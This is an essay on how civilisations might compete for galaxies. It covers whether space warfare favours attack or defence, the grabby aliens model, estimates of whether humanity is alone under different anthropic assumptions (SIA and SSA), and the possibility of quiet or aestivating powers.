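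In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin takes Earth's survival as evidence that no hostile civilisation controls a galaxy near us. Earth's survival is good evidence against a power that destroys every inhabited planet it sees, but much weaker evidence against one that waits until a species tries to leave.

### Fighting over settled galaxies

If defenders have the advantage, an early power can keep everything it reached first, but a latecomer can also keep the galaxies it has filled. If attackers have the advantage, the stronger side, probably the early power, may take everything it wants.

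Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) analyses a war between two civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Both have reached the limits of technology under known physics. Millidge concludes that an attacker would need far more resources than the defender and would probably lose more than it could gain. Such a war might last millions or billions of years and permanently damage both sides. An attacker might still fight out of ideological hatred, or because the defender was young and unprepared.

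**Lasers.** An attacker could aim lasers from across its galaxy at a single planet in another. Wiblin puts the combined power reaching the planet at 10³⁵ watts. Breaking Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which the beams would deliver in about two milliseconds. The defender would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

It may be impossible to focus the beams that tightly. Light of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D spreads over a distance L into a spot with a radius of about

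r = 1.22λL/D.

For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, mirrors 1,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot 29 million kilometres in radius in the other galaxy. To shrink the radius to 300 kilometres, the attacker would need a mirror, or a perfectly synchronised array, about 100 million kilometres wide. An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, puts the required width at least a thousand times greater, but that figure does not follow from its own formula.

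The beams could destroy a planet even if they were poorly focused. In the wider spot, Earth would receive 28 billion times normal sunlight and could break apart in about 13 hours. The attacker would see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, but stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit after that delay. A habitat that keeps changing course is much safer, because the attacker can't predict where it will be when the beams arrive.

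A cautious defender would therefore spread its population and industry across billions of mobile habitats, with fuel taken from stars. An attacker using 10³⁵ watts would need more than 200 million years to sweep the whole disc of the Milky Way, 100,000 light years across, with enough energy to melt ten centimetres of steel everywhere. Meanwhile, habitats could move into places the beams had already passed. According to the review, scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. An attacker could detect the heat, but it would show where the habitats had been millions of years before.

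A solid projectile travelling at close to light speed can search for targets and steer as it approaches. Because it is slower than light, a defender who sees the launch has d(1/v − 1) years of warning, where d is the distance in light years and v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed.

| Distance | Warning at 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (nearest star) | 4.2 years | 5.6 months | 15 days |
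| 1,000 light years | 1,000 years | 110 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender can push the projectile off course without destroying it, by using lasers to boil material off one side. The review's objection is that this would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to give a million-tonne projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres per second. But at 90 per cent of light speed, the projectile carries about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker has used roughly a million times as much energy as the defender would need.

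The review's figure allows 4,000 seconds to push the projectile 100 kilometres sideways. This is the time the projectile takes to cover the last light hour. If the defender first sees it from a light hour away, the light takes 3,600 of those seconds to arrive, and a laser pulse sent in reply meets the projectile only 210 seconds before impact. The push must then be 19 times as strong. The defender still spends about 60,000 times less than the attacker, but it has to repeat this for every projectile and must not miss many.

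To take territory, an attacker has to send ships that can stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's argument that such ships must carry their braking fuel and that their exhaust would point at the defender for thousands of years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a probe that uses fission to stop from half light speed weighs more than a million times as much as its payload. Magnetic sails would save fuel by braking against the thin gas between galaxies, but they would give off radiation that the defender could see.

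A 30-gram payload may be enough to settle an empty galaxy, but invaders of an occupied one face defenders with established industry. The defenders can replace losses from nearby, while reinforcements from Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way.

Cosmic expansion helps defenders over longer distances. Each time cosmic distances double, a coasting projectile loses half its momentum and a beam of light loses half its energy. Eventually no attack can cross the distance, so the defender only has to survive until then. This does not protect the Milky Way from Andromeda, since both belong to the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

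### When attackers could win

The defender's advantages are smallest between neighbouring stars, where defenders get little warning and attackers have fresher information. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) compares such conflicts to the Cold War and expects attackers to have the advantage. An asteroid could strike a planet from almost any direction, and its victims might have no time to respond and no way to tell who sent it. A planet cannot dodge or retreat behind fortifications, and a single successful strike could end a civilisation whose whole population lives on one planet.

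Millidge's conclusion depends on both sides being equally advanced and well prepared, an assumption the review calls circular. The assumption is reasonable for two mature civilisations, but not for an early power facing a latecomer still on its home planet. Earth is a predictable target, and humanity has no defences against such weapons and could not strike back. The defender's advantage would apply to us only after we had spread out.

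A mature latecomer could still be much smaller than the early power. Suppose an attacker has to spend k joules for every joule the defender spends. If the defender devotes a fraction f of its resources R to defence, conquest costs kfR and yields at most R. It therefore pays only if

kf < 1.

Guesses at k for a war between two stars run from 5 to 20, though no calculation supports them. To make conquest unprofitable, a defender has to spend 20 per cent of its resources if k is 5, or 5 per cent if k is 20.

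An attacker that does not care about profit needs only enough resources to win. In Olson's two-civilisation model, the early power has 9 times as much territory as the latecomer when both travel at 75 per cent of light speed. If the early power could use all its resources in the attack, it could overwhelm a latecomer that devoted everything to defence if k is 5, but not if k is 20. Distance makes the attack harder, because most of the early power's galaxies are very far from the latecomer's.

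Attackers also have an easier task if they only want to destroy, because they can ruin a galaxy without landing there or keeping anything in it. Self-copying machines might slip past the defender's sensors and multiply inside its territory, where they could attack without the long delays of an attack from outside. A defender that finds them early can destroy them with local weapons, but if it finds them late, it may face an enemy with an industry as large as its own.

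The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a sufficiently violent event might create a bubble of a more stable one. The bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with almost no warning and no known defence. It would be useless for conquest because it would leave nothing to capture, but it could appeal to someone who wanted the region empty, or serve as a threat. Only galaxies outside the starting point's reachable universe would be safe.

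### What would decide the balance

Much depends on how far away a defender can detect a small, cold projectile. Halving the detection distance halves the time available to deflect it and doubles the push needed. A defender could place sensors far outside its galaxy, along with clouds of dust to make projectiles glow, but it would need them in every direction from which an attack might come.

The minimum size of a self-copying probe also matters, because a 500-tonne machine gives off a great deal of energy as it brakes, while a 30-gram payload gives off much less and may be easy to overlook. The time a probe needs to build an industry matters as much as its size. Patrols have many chances to find a probe that needs a million years, but if it needs only ten, a defender would have to keep watch in nearly every star system.

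For lasers, the main unknown is how many separate mirrors an attacker can synchronise. According to the review, light is too slow to coordinate a galaxy-wide array during a battle. But an attacker could set the timing long in advance to attack a star or planet. The signal delay would make it much harder to redirect the beams towards moving habitats.

The laws of physics determine whether vacuum decay or a similar chain reaction is possible, so better sensors and weapons cannot settle the question. If a civilisation could trigger such a reaction with the energy of a single star, even a perfect defence against lasers, projectiles and invaders would not protect a galaxy.

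### How a race can waste what the rivals want

Rivals that fear losing a region may spend a large part of its value on getting there first. Economists have a simple model of such contests. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V, a rival that spends x while the others spend X can expect to gain

Vx/(x + X) − x.

When n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V, each does best by spending V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend V(n − 1)/n, which is half the prize for two rivals and 90 per cent of it for ten.

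Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies evolutionary reasoning to space colonisation. If nothing can travel faster than light, colonists who stop to make careful use of each system fall behind those who move on quickly. The frontier will eventually consist of the descendants of the fastest colonists, whatever the founders wanted. These colonists may use up one system's resources to reach the next, even if everyone would have been better off moving more slowly.

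A ship needs 3.5 times as much energy to travel at 99.9 per cent of light speed as at 99 per cent, and on a journey of 100,000 light years it arrives only about 900 years earlier. A civilisation with no competitors would gain little from this. But if a rival would otherwise arrive 500 years ahead of it, the extra speed lets it reach the star system first and claim it.

The waste would be small if using more resources soon stopped improving a rival's chances. Half an hour of the Sun's energy output is trivial compared with a galaxy, even if ten rivals each use that much. The waste would be much larger if a rival could always improve its chances by launching more probes, making them heavier or turning more of each system into launch equipment.

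Defence may take more resources than the race, because it continues for as long as anyone might attack. Mobile habitats use energy less efficiently than an orderly Dyson swarm, and sensors and weapons need constant maintenance. If a defender has to devote a fifth of its resources to keeping an attacker away, it loses the use of that fifth even if no attack ever comes. Rivals could avoid most of this defence by dividing the stars before anyone launched, but each would have to be sure that the others had not already started in secret.

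## How likely is it that another civilisation is already ahead of us?

Nobody has detected another civilisation, and estimates of the chance that we have rivals range from about 10 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The disagreement is partly about the biological question of how often planets produce intelligent life, which we do not know, but more about the philosophical question of what we can infer from our own existence.

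The best-known model comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). In this model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they hold and stop civilisations like ours arising there. Hanson and colleagues estimate that these civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, although we can't see any of them.

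### How hard steps affect timing

The model starts from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 idea that life may have to pass through several "hard steps" before it produces a civilisation. A step is hard if it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one.

Suppose a hard step takes 100 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion. The chance of completing the step in time is about 5 per cent. If a planet must complete n hard steps in order, its chance of finishing them all within a time T is about

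Tⁿ / (n! a₁a₂…aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the average times the steps take. With two steps of 100 billion years each, the chance is about 1 in 800.

Fewer planets produce a civilisation if the steps are harder, and a planet's chance depends more strongly on how long it stays habitable if there are more of them. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

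Earth's history gives a rough idea of n, the number of hard steps. On the few planets that complete every step within their habitable lifetime T, each step takes about T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it is, and about the same amount of habitable time is left at the end. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain, which implies 3.9 steps (5.4/1.1 − 1). Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5 steps by the same calculation. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

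### Why our date looks early

If there are several hard steps, most civilisations should arise on planets that last much longer than Earth. About 95 per cent of stars outlive the Sun, and the smallest, red dwarfs, can last 2,000 times as long. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so these stars are still early in their lives. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of civilisations should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

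"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that we arose early because later civilisations will have no room to arise. If grabby civilisations, which expand and keep the space they reach, fill the universe within the next few billion years, no new civilisation can arise in empty space after that. Red dwarfs will shine for trillions of years more, but their planets will already be taken. Our date is very early compared with all the civilisations that could have arisen in a universe that stayed empty, but ordinary among those that arise before the universe fills.

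This explanation does not depend on what alien life is like. Another explanation for when we appeared is that red dwarfs cannot support life, which requires ruling out every form of life that might survive there, including life on planets covered by oceans.

### Fitting the model to what we see

The model has three parameters. One is the power n, which comes from Earth's history.

The answer also depends on the rate at which grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin, so we are equally likely to be anywhere in the order of arrival. This assumption lets them estimate the timescale on which these civilisations appear to within about a factor of two. Our date counts as evidence even if we never expand, provided that we had some chance of doing so.

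The last parameter is expansion speed, which can be estimated from the fact that we see no other civilisations in the sky. A typical grabby civilisation close enough to see would look much larger than the full moon. We should see many of them if their ships are slow, but if their ships travel at nearly the speed of light, they would arrive soon after we could first see them.

Ships travelling at a fraction v of light speed could have reached us by now from only v³ of the places and times from which light could have reached us. At 30 per cent of light speed, that is about 3 per cent, so nearly every civilisation whose light had reached us would still be on its way. At 90 per cent of light speed, it is 73 per cent. Since we see nobody, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

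With these estimates, our descendants would meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The time depends on both speed and n:

| Speed | Power n | Time until we meet someone (middle half of outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 6 | 490 million to 2.2 billion years |
| 75% | 12 | 190 million to 880 million years |

Each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, the reachable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies, so even 30 million is less than 0.1 per cent of them. In Olson's crowded scenario, a civilisation starting now also gets a number in this range, about 280,000.

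Under the model, a rival in our own galaxy is unlikely. If n is six, we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 civilisations stay quiet for every one that becomes grabby. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years.

The estimate of speed depends on whether we could recognise a grabby civilisation's territory. If the changes such civilisations make are too subtle for us to have noticed, the fact that we haven't seen any is not evidence about how fast they expand, and slow expanders could be common.

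### Is humanity early at all?

The case for a deadline is only as strong as the evidence that we are early. That evidence assumes that advanced life must pass through several hard steps and that planets around long-lived stars can be habitable, and critics doubt both assumptions.

A planet has to orbit close to a red dwarf to stay warm, so one side may always face the star, and flares may strip away the atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that, with six hard steps, the longer lives of red dwarfs are such an advantage that nearly all of these stars would have to be barren to remove the puzzle. Nobody has yet shown that they are barren or found life near one.

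*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the idea that hard steps exist, using evidence about how life and Earth's surface changed together. It proposes that the evolution of something like humans was more predictable than Carter's model implies. If so, civilisations would not need enormous amounts of time to evolve, and long-lived planets would lose most of their advantage. The paper presents this as a testable alternative and does not claim to refute the hard-steps model.

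Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* raises a different objection. It argues that Hanson and colleagues compare us with two different groups. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with other planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, but they show that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on every kind of planet.

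Compared only with civilisations on planets like Earth, ours arose at an ordinary time, because star formation is declining and nearly all such civilisations will arise within the next 50 billion years. Compared with civilisations on every kind of planet, ours looks early if we assume that there are many hard steps and that long-lived planets are habitable. Our date is evidence against those assumptions, since it would be less surprising if there were few hard steps or if long-lived planets were barren.

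A deadline could still explain why we are early, but so could a lack of planets that stay habitable for long. In one version of the model, the prior probability that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years is 0.3 per cent, but it rises to 55 per cent after taking account of our date and planet under the self-sampling assumption (SSA). This seems to me the most damaging objection to the argument from earliness, because it removes much of the need for a deadline even if we accept the hard steps.

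The universe could be crowded even if we are not early. Kipping leaves out hard steps and assumes that civilisations could begin launching self-replicating probes when the universe was 4.5 billion years old. About one launch per million galaxies is then enough to fill half the universe by today if the probes travel at 10 per cent of light speed, or one per billion galaxies if they travel at nearly light speed.

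### Why we might be alone

In Kipping's model, the universe is about half full only within a narrow range of launch rates. If launches are ten times as common as the rate that fills half of it, 99.9 per cent of space is already full, and if they are a tenth as common, only 7 per cent is. We do not know the true rate to anywhere near a factor of ten, so the universe is probably either nearly full or nearly empty. Nearly empty looks more likely because nobody has taken our own region, unless our existence gives us some reason to favour hypotheses in which the universe is crowded.

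In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in detail that we could easily be alone. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. People often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of planets with life and the time a civilisation lasts. They usually use a single best guess for each factor, which Sandberg and colleagues argue hides how uncertain the answer is.

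"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simple example to show how average estimates can mislead. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together, which makes their product tiny.

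Sandberg and colleagues repeated this with other researchers' published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation, drawing one estimate at random for each factor. The average number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way was 53 million, but there was a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 10 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 20 per cent.

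Those published guesses probably understate the uncertainty. Life might begin easily in any warm pond, or it might require an extremely unlikely arrangement of molecules. Sandberg and colleagues argue that, given current science, the fraction of suitable planets that have life is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Sandberg and colleagues' probability distributions give a 38 per cent chance that fewer than one civilisation now exists in the observable universe.

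Only civilisations within 33 billion light years could compete with us for galaxies, and the observable universe extends to about 46 billion. If we are alone in it, we have no rivals at present. Others might still arise later, but we would have a head start.

These calculations do not treat our existence as evidence that civilisations are common. People who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) think this leaves out the most important evidence.

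### What SIA changes

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, work out what SIA implies for expanding civilisations. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear in free space, q the fraction of them that go on to expand, and v the speed of their ships. The number that find themselves in our position, at our date and in a region nobody has taken, is proportional to

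γ exp(−γqv³s),

where s is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation and cosmic expansion. The exponential is the fraction of space that is still free.

Doubling γ doubles the number of civilisations in our position when civilisations are rare, but once they are common, raising γ lowers that number because less space is left for civilisations like ours to arise in. The number is greatest when 37 per cent of space is still unoccupied. SIA therefore favours a universe that is fairly crowded but not full.

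Suppose we begin by treating every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely, over a very wide range. Under SIA, the fraction of space already taken today is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent. SIA gives almost no weight to the possibility that we are alone, which was prominent in the calculations of Sandberg and colleagues, because hypotheses on which life is extremely rare contain too few observers like us.

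Other civilisations will colonise more space before our ships can reach it. One simulation combines SIA with wide uncertainty about the origin of life, similar to that of Sandberg and colleagues. In it, civilisations take about 4.5 billion years to evolve, send out ships at 80 per cent of light speed and keep whatever they reach first. On average, others have colonised 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time our ships arrive.

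We reach the remaining 5 per cent first. If we had not expanded, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of that (rounded to about 70 per cent in the summary of the results), and the rest would have stayed empty. Their share falls to 49 per cent when the simulation makes early planets more common, and rises to 81 per cent when planets form later and civilisations take longer to evolve.

The 5 per cent is an average over very different outcomes. At the median estimate of how common expanding civilisations are, we get only 0.5 per cent of the reachable universe. The average is ten times higher because they may be much rarer, in which case we get far more.

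### What an empty sky tells us

SIA also makes slow expansion more probable, because more of the universe then stays free for longer and more civilisations like ours can arise. Olson and Ord show that SIA divides the prior probability of each expansion speed v by v³. Suppose we initially think the practical speed limit is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of light speed. The slower limit leaves room for 729 times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA raises its probability from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

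A failed search for other civilisations pushes the other way. If many civilisations are expanding slowly, we should be able to see some of them. When a search that would have found a fraction f of the visible expanders finds none, we should divide the prior probability of each speed by

v³ + f(1 − v³)

instead of by v³. In the example with two speeds, the result changes quickly as searches improve:

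| Share of visible expanders the search would have found | Probability that the limit is 10% of light speed |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| All | 50% |

A complete search that found nobody would therefore cancel the effect of SIA on speed. It would also reduce the average fraction of space already taken. With the same starting assumption about γ, that fraction would fall from 50 to 11 per cent if ships travel at half light speed, but only to 42 per cent if they travel at 90 per cent of light speed. The drop is smaller for faster ships because there are fewer places where a civilisation could be visible without having reached us.

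Olson and Ord do not estimate how complete existing searches are. An earlier survey of 100,000 galaxies, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, looked for waste heat from civilisations using most of a galaxy's starlight and found none using more than 85 per cent. This is useful evidence against very conspicuous civilisations, but the survey covered a tiny part of the universe and would have missed a civilisation that used much less energy.

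SIA also raises the probability that few civilisations expand, because more space then stays free for civilisations like ours. It divides the prior probability of each value of q, the fraction of civilisations that expand, by q. If we start out thinking that q is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 100, SIA gives a 98 per cent probability to 1 in 100. We may therefore be less likely to become a serious competitor than we thought, whether because of extinction, a lack of technology or a decision to stay at home. No search can reverse this effect, and only a successful expansion of our own would.

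### The same model under different rules

The Center on Long-Term Risk applied several rules of reasoning in one model, which makes it easier to see how much the choice of rule matters. The model includes the number and difficulty of hard steps, the habitability of long-lived planets and the early universe, and the speed and frequency of expansion. It then accounts for when we appeared, the age of our planet and the absence of visible expanding civilisations.

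For SSA, the model tries one reference class that contains only observers in civilisations that have not expanded, and another that also includes everyone in the expanding ones. Here is the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe, from three starting views about how easily civilisations arise:

| Rule | Easily | Middle view | With difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
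| SSA, civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Whether we should expect other civilisations to exist depends far more on the choice between the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) than on our initial view of how easily civilisations arise. Someone who starts out thinking they arise with great difficulty should still be almost certain that others exist if they use SIA, while someone who starts out thinking they arise easily should still expect us to be alone if they use SSA.

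The SSA results depend heavily on how long planets stay habitable. When the model starts with much vaguer assumptions but requires some planets to stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone falls to 59 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent if we also allow for expanders we have not noticed. Evidence of life around red dwarfs would therefore make rivals more likely under SSA, but would matter much less under SIA.

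The scenario that best fits our observations has about 7,000 grabby civilisations in a region the size of the observable universe. In this scenario, they already control 22 per cent of space, and we would eventually get about 0.1 per cent of what we can affect. SSA does not make this scenario probable, because it gives more weight overall to the many scenarios in which we are alone.

A third approach assigns each scenario a weight in our decisions, without using our existence to change its probability. If exact copies of us exist elsewhere in a very large universe, they will make the same choice as we do. A scenario therefore counts for more if it contains more copies of us, or if each copy's descendants control more resources.

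How much weight we should give to scenarios in which we are alone depends on what we value. Someone who wants to increase total wellbeing should give them only 0.2 per cent of the weight, while someone who wants to raise average wellbeing should give them 89 per cent, because our influence on the average is greatest when nobody else controls much. These weights are for making decisions, so the 0.2 per cent figure does not mean that we have a 99.8 per cent chance of meeting anyone.

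The single scenario with the most weight for total wellbeing leaves latecomers much more space than the one that best fits our observations. It has about 150 grabby civilisations in a region the size of the observable universe, and we get 49 per cent of the volume we could have taken if we were alone. Weighting by total wellbeing favours emptier universes than SIA does, because it gives more weight to scenarios in which we control more.

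Another estimate based on these results is that others would take at least 84 per cent of our future territory if we never expanded. The same calculation with the simulation described earlier gives a more cautious figure of 64 per cent. Both assume that our choices matter mainly through our exact copies. If we count only the direct effects of our own choices, the figure is probably below 50 per cent, because scenarios in which we are alone then have much more weight.

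The 84 per cent figure concerns galaxies that we would reach first and that others would reach later, so it does not mean that we would get only 16 per cent of the reachable universe. It could be too low, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth if we died out. It could also be too high, because some stars would burn out before anyone else arrived. A rough allowance for this reduces it to 79 per cent.

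### Objections to SIA

The strongest claims that we have rivals depend on whether SIA or counting copies is sound reasoning. In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, a philosopher has to choose between two theories of physics that fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Under SIA, the philosopher should be almost certain of the theory with more observers without doing any experiment, and should remain confident even after an experiment that favours the other theory by a factor of a million.

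A person who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) can become almost certain that other civilisations exist without finding a trace of life beyond Earth. Defenders of SIA can reply that our existence is evidence too, because if life were a thousand times more common, a planet like ours would be a thousand times more likely to have produced us. But this reply works only if we should reason as though we might not have existed, which supporters of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reject.

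*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* presents a problem for both rules. A civilisation that fills a galaxy could have far more members than one confined to a planet. Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand expands, but that each of these has a billion times as many members as one that does not. A randomly chosen observer is then about a million times more likely to belong to an expanding civilisation than to one like ours. Since we do not belong to an expanding civilisation, either almost no civilisations grow that large or our reasoning about observers is mistaken.

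Olson and Ord do not need to count the members of these huge civilisations, because the total number of observers cancels out of their calculation, leaving only observers with the same information as us. They can therefore compare hypotheses, but their calculation does not explain why we find ourselves in such an unusual position.

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many civilisations like ours whether life is common or rare. In that case, we cannot compare hypotheses by counting those civilisations. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead compares the numbers within a very large but finite region. This is a reasonable way to get an answer, but it does not follow from SIA itself.

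SIA makes one prediction we could test. Olson and Ord expect projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send tiny probes at 20 per cent of light speed, to run into unexpected difficulties. If much faster ships began to look practical, and searches had not been complete enough to explain this, we would have reason to doubt either SIA or the model. The prediction that our survival is in greater danger would also lose support.

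None of these objections shows that SSA is right, and there is no agreed way to choose its reference class. Someone who trusts the two rules equally could average their results from the middle starting view, which gives about a 43 per cent chance that we are alone. That seems a better summary of the evidence than near certainty in either direction.

### How much each estimate leaves for us

The estimates below measure different things. Some give a share of space, while others give the chance that we have no rivals at all.

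| Estimate | What it implies for our share | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, less than 0.1% of the reachable universe | We are early, and a deadline explains why |
| Olson and Ord, before any search | Half of space still free today, on average | SIA, with every order of magnitude of γ equally likely at the start |
| Simulation using SIA | 5% of the reachable universe on average, but 0.5% at the median estimate of how common expanders are | Our existence favours hypotheses with many civilisations |
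| Center on Long-Term Risk, best-fitting scenario | About 0.1% of what we can affect | Civilisations like ours are common and typical |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, scenario with most weight for total wellbeing | 49% of what we could take alone | Scenarios count for more if they contain more copies of us with more resources |
| Estimate of what others would take without us | No share given, but others would take at least 84% of our territory if we never expanded | Our choices matter mainly through exact copies |
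| Center on Long-Term Risk, SSA | An 85 to 89% chance that we have no rivals | Planets around long-lived stars may be barren |
| Sandberg and colleagues | A 10% chance that we have no rivals using published guesses, or 38% using their own distributions | Life may be extremely rare, and our existence is not evidence against this |

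## Could one power already rule our region, and could its plan last?

An early power could already control the Milky Way without our knowing, if it expanded quietly. Our share of the future would then depend on what its plan allows latecomers and whether its scattered settlements still follow that plan.

### Expanding without visible changes

A quiet power spreads widely and holds what it reaches, like the grabby civilisations in Hanson's model. But it lets life evolve in its territory and steps in only when a young species might become a rival. The territory looks like untouched space from a distance, and perhaps from inside as well. Such a power may have watched many species reach our stage, and its probes could be in the Solar System now. Grabby and quiet powers could both exist, each ruling its own region.

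The obvious objection is that a quiet power has no reason to leave nearly all of its starlight unused. Supporters of the idea suggest several. A power might stay united more easily without large industries around many stars, which would give local factions the means to rebel. It might want to study young species to learn about powers it will meet later. It might hide because it doesn't know whether others are hostile. Quiet powers might also act together against anyone who builds conspicuously, much as a coalition of states would undo a seizure of international waters.

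A ruling power's curiosity about young species would explain why it leaves Earth alone, but not why billions of lifeless star systems remain unused. A wish to hide would explain that, but a rival that sends probes to every galaxy will find the hidden power anyway. The wish to stay united fits best, because a power that fears its settlements has a reason to keep them small. A power might also have motives that we can't imagine, though this reply could defend almost any hypothesis about aliens.

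Critics also doubt that everyone would stay quiet, since a single defiant faction could start building where others can see it. Within one power, a loyal majority could suppress such factions while they were small. Separate powers would not need to agree to stay quiet, because if the first civilisation to expand in our part of the universe was a quiet one, it could impose its policy on a region a billion light years across, whatever anyone did farther away. If it expanded at half the speed of light, it would need a head start of a billion years.

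Quiet powers might also lose space to grabby ones, because a power that uses only a little of each star's energy may launch slower ships. In Olson's crowded model, quiet powers whose ships were 10 per cent slower would have to appear 37 per cent more often to take as much space as grabby ones. But launching light probes takes so little of a star's output that a quiet power could probably send them at full speed without being noticed. A grabby civilisation could even expand more slowly if it put building a huge swarm of collectors around every star ahead of its next launch.

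### Why anthropic reasoning favours quiet powers

More civilisations like ours can arise under quiet powers than under grabby ones. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations would reach our stage in some region if nobody stopped them, but that expanding powers take 90 per cent of the region first. Only 100 of these civilisations arise if the powers are grabby, whereas all 1,000 do if the powers are quiet. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of quiet powers by ten. Someone who initially gave quiet powers a 10 per cent probability would raise it to 53 per cent.

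Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were chosen at random from all civilisations at our stage. Suppose that quiet powers hold 45 per cent of space, grabby powers hold another 45 per cent and the rest is free. Civilisations at our stage can arise only in the free space and the quiet territory, so the chance that we live under a quiet power is 45 out of 55, or 82 per cent.

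Our existence favours any hypothesis that lets young civilisations arise. If nobody can cross interstellar space, all 1,000 civilisations in the example arise too, so SIA gives us no reason to prefer quiet rule to no rule. Simulations could also reverse the result, because a grabby civilisation might use its extra energy to simulate far more observers like us than evolve naturally. However, a quiet power might also run many simulations to prepare for rivals.

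Even if the argument is right, it doesn't imply that a quiet power would take good care of us. The argument favours territories with many living planets, and a power with millions of such planets may not guard any one closely.

Unlike grabby civilisations, quiet powers set no deadline that would explain why we appeared early. One reply is that we may not be early at all. Another is that quiet powers might set a deadline later, because meeting a rival would give them less reason to hide. They might then use every star and stop new life from arising. The first reply is more convincing, because the second needs an extra assumption about what quiet powers will do. But if the second is right, latecomers could lose their freedom because two powers met without their knowledge.

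### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose the aestivation hypothesis, which holds that early powers have claimed their resources and are now mostly inactive, waiting for the universe to cool so that they can do more computation with the same energy. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.

A computer that erases one bit of information at temperature T must spend at least

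E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Physicists call this Landauer's limit. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means retracing its steps instead of deleting its intermediate results. It still has to erase bits when it corrects errors.

The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A computer that releases its heat into this background needs at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules to erase one bit. The background cools as space expands, and in roughly a trillion years it will reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, because accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation of its own that never cools further. Erasing a bit will then take about 10³⁰ times less energy than today. If a civilisation could turn all of the Earth's mass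 into energy at that point, it could erase about 100 times as many bits as it could by turning the whole observable universe into energy now.

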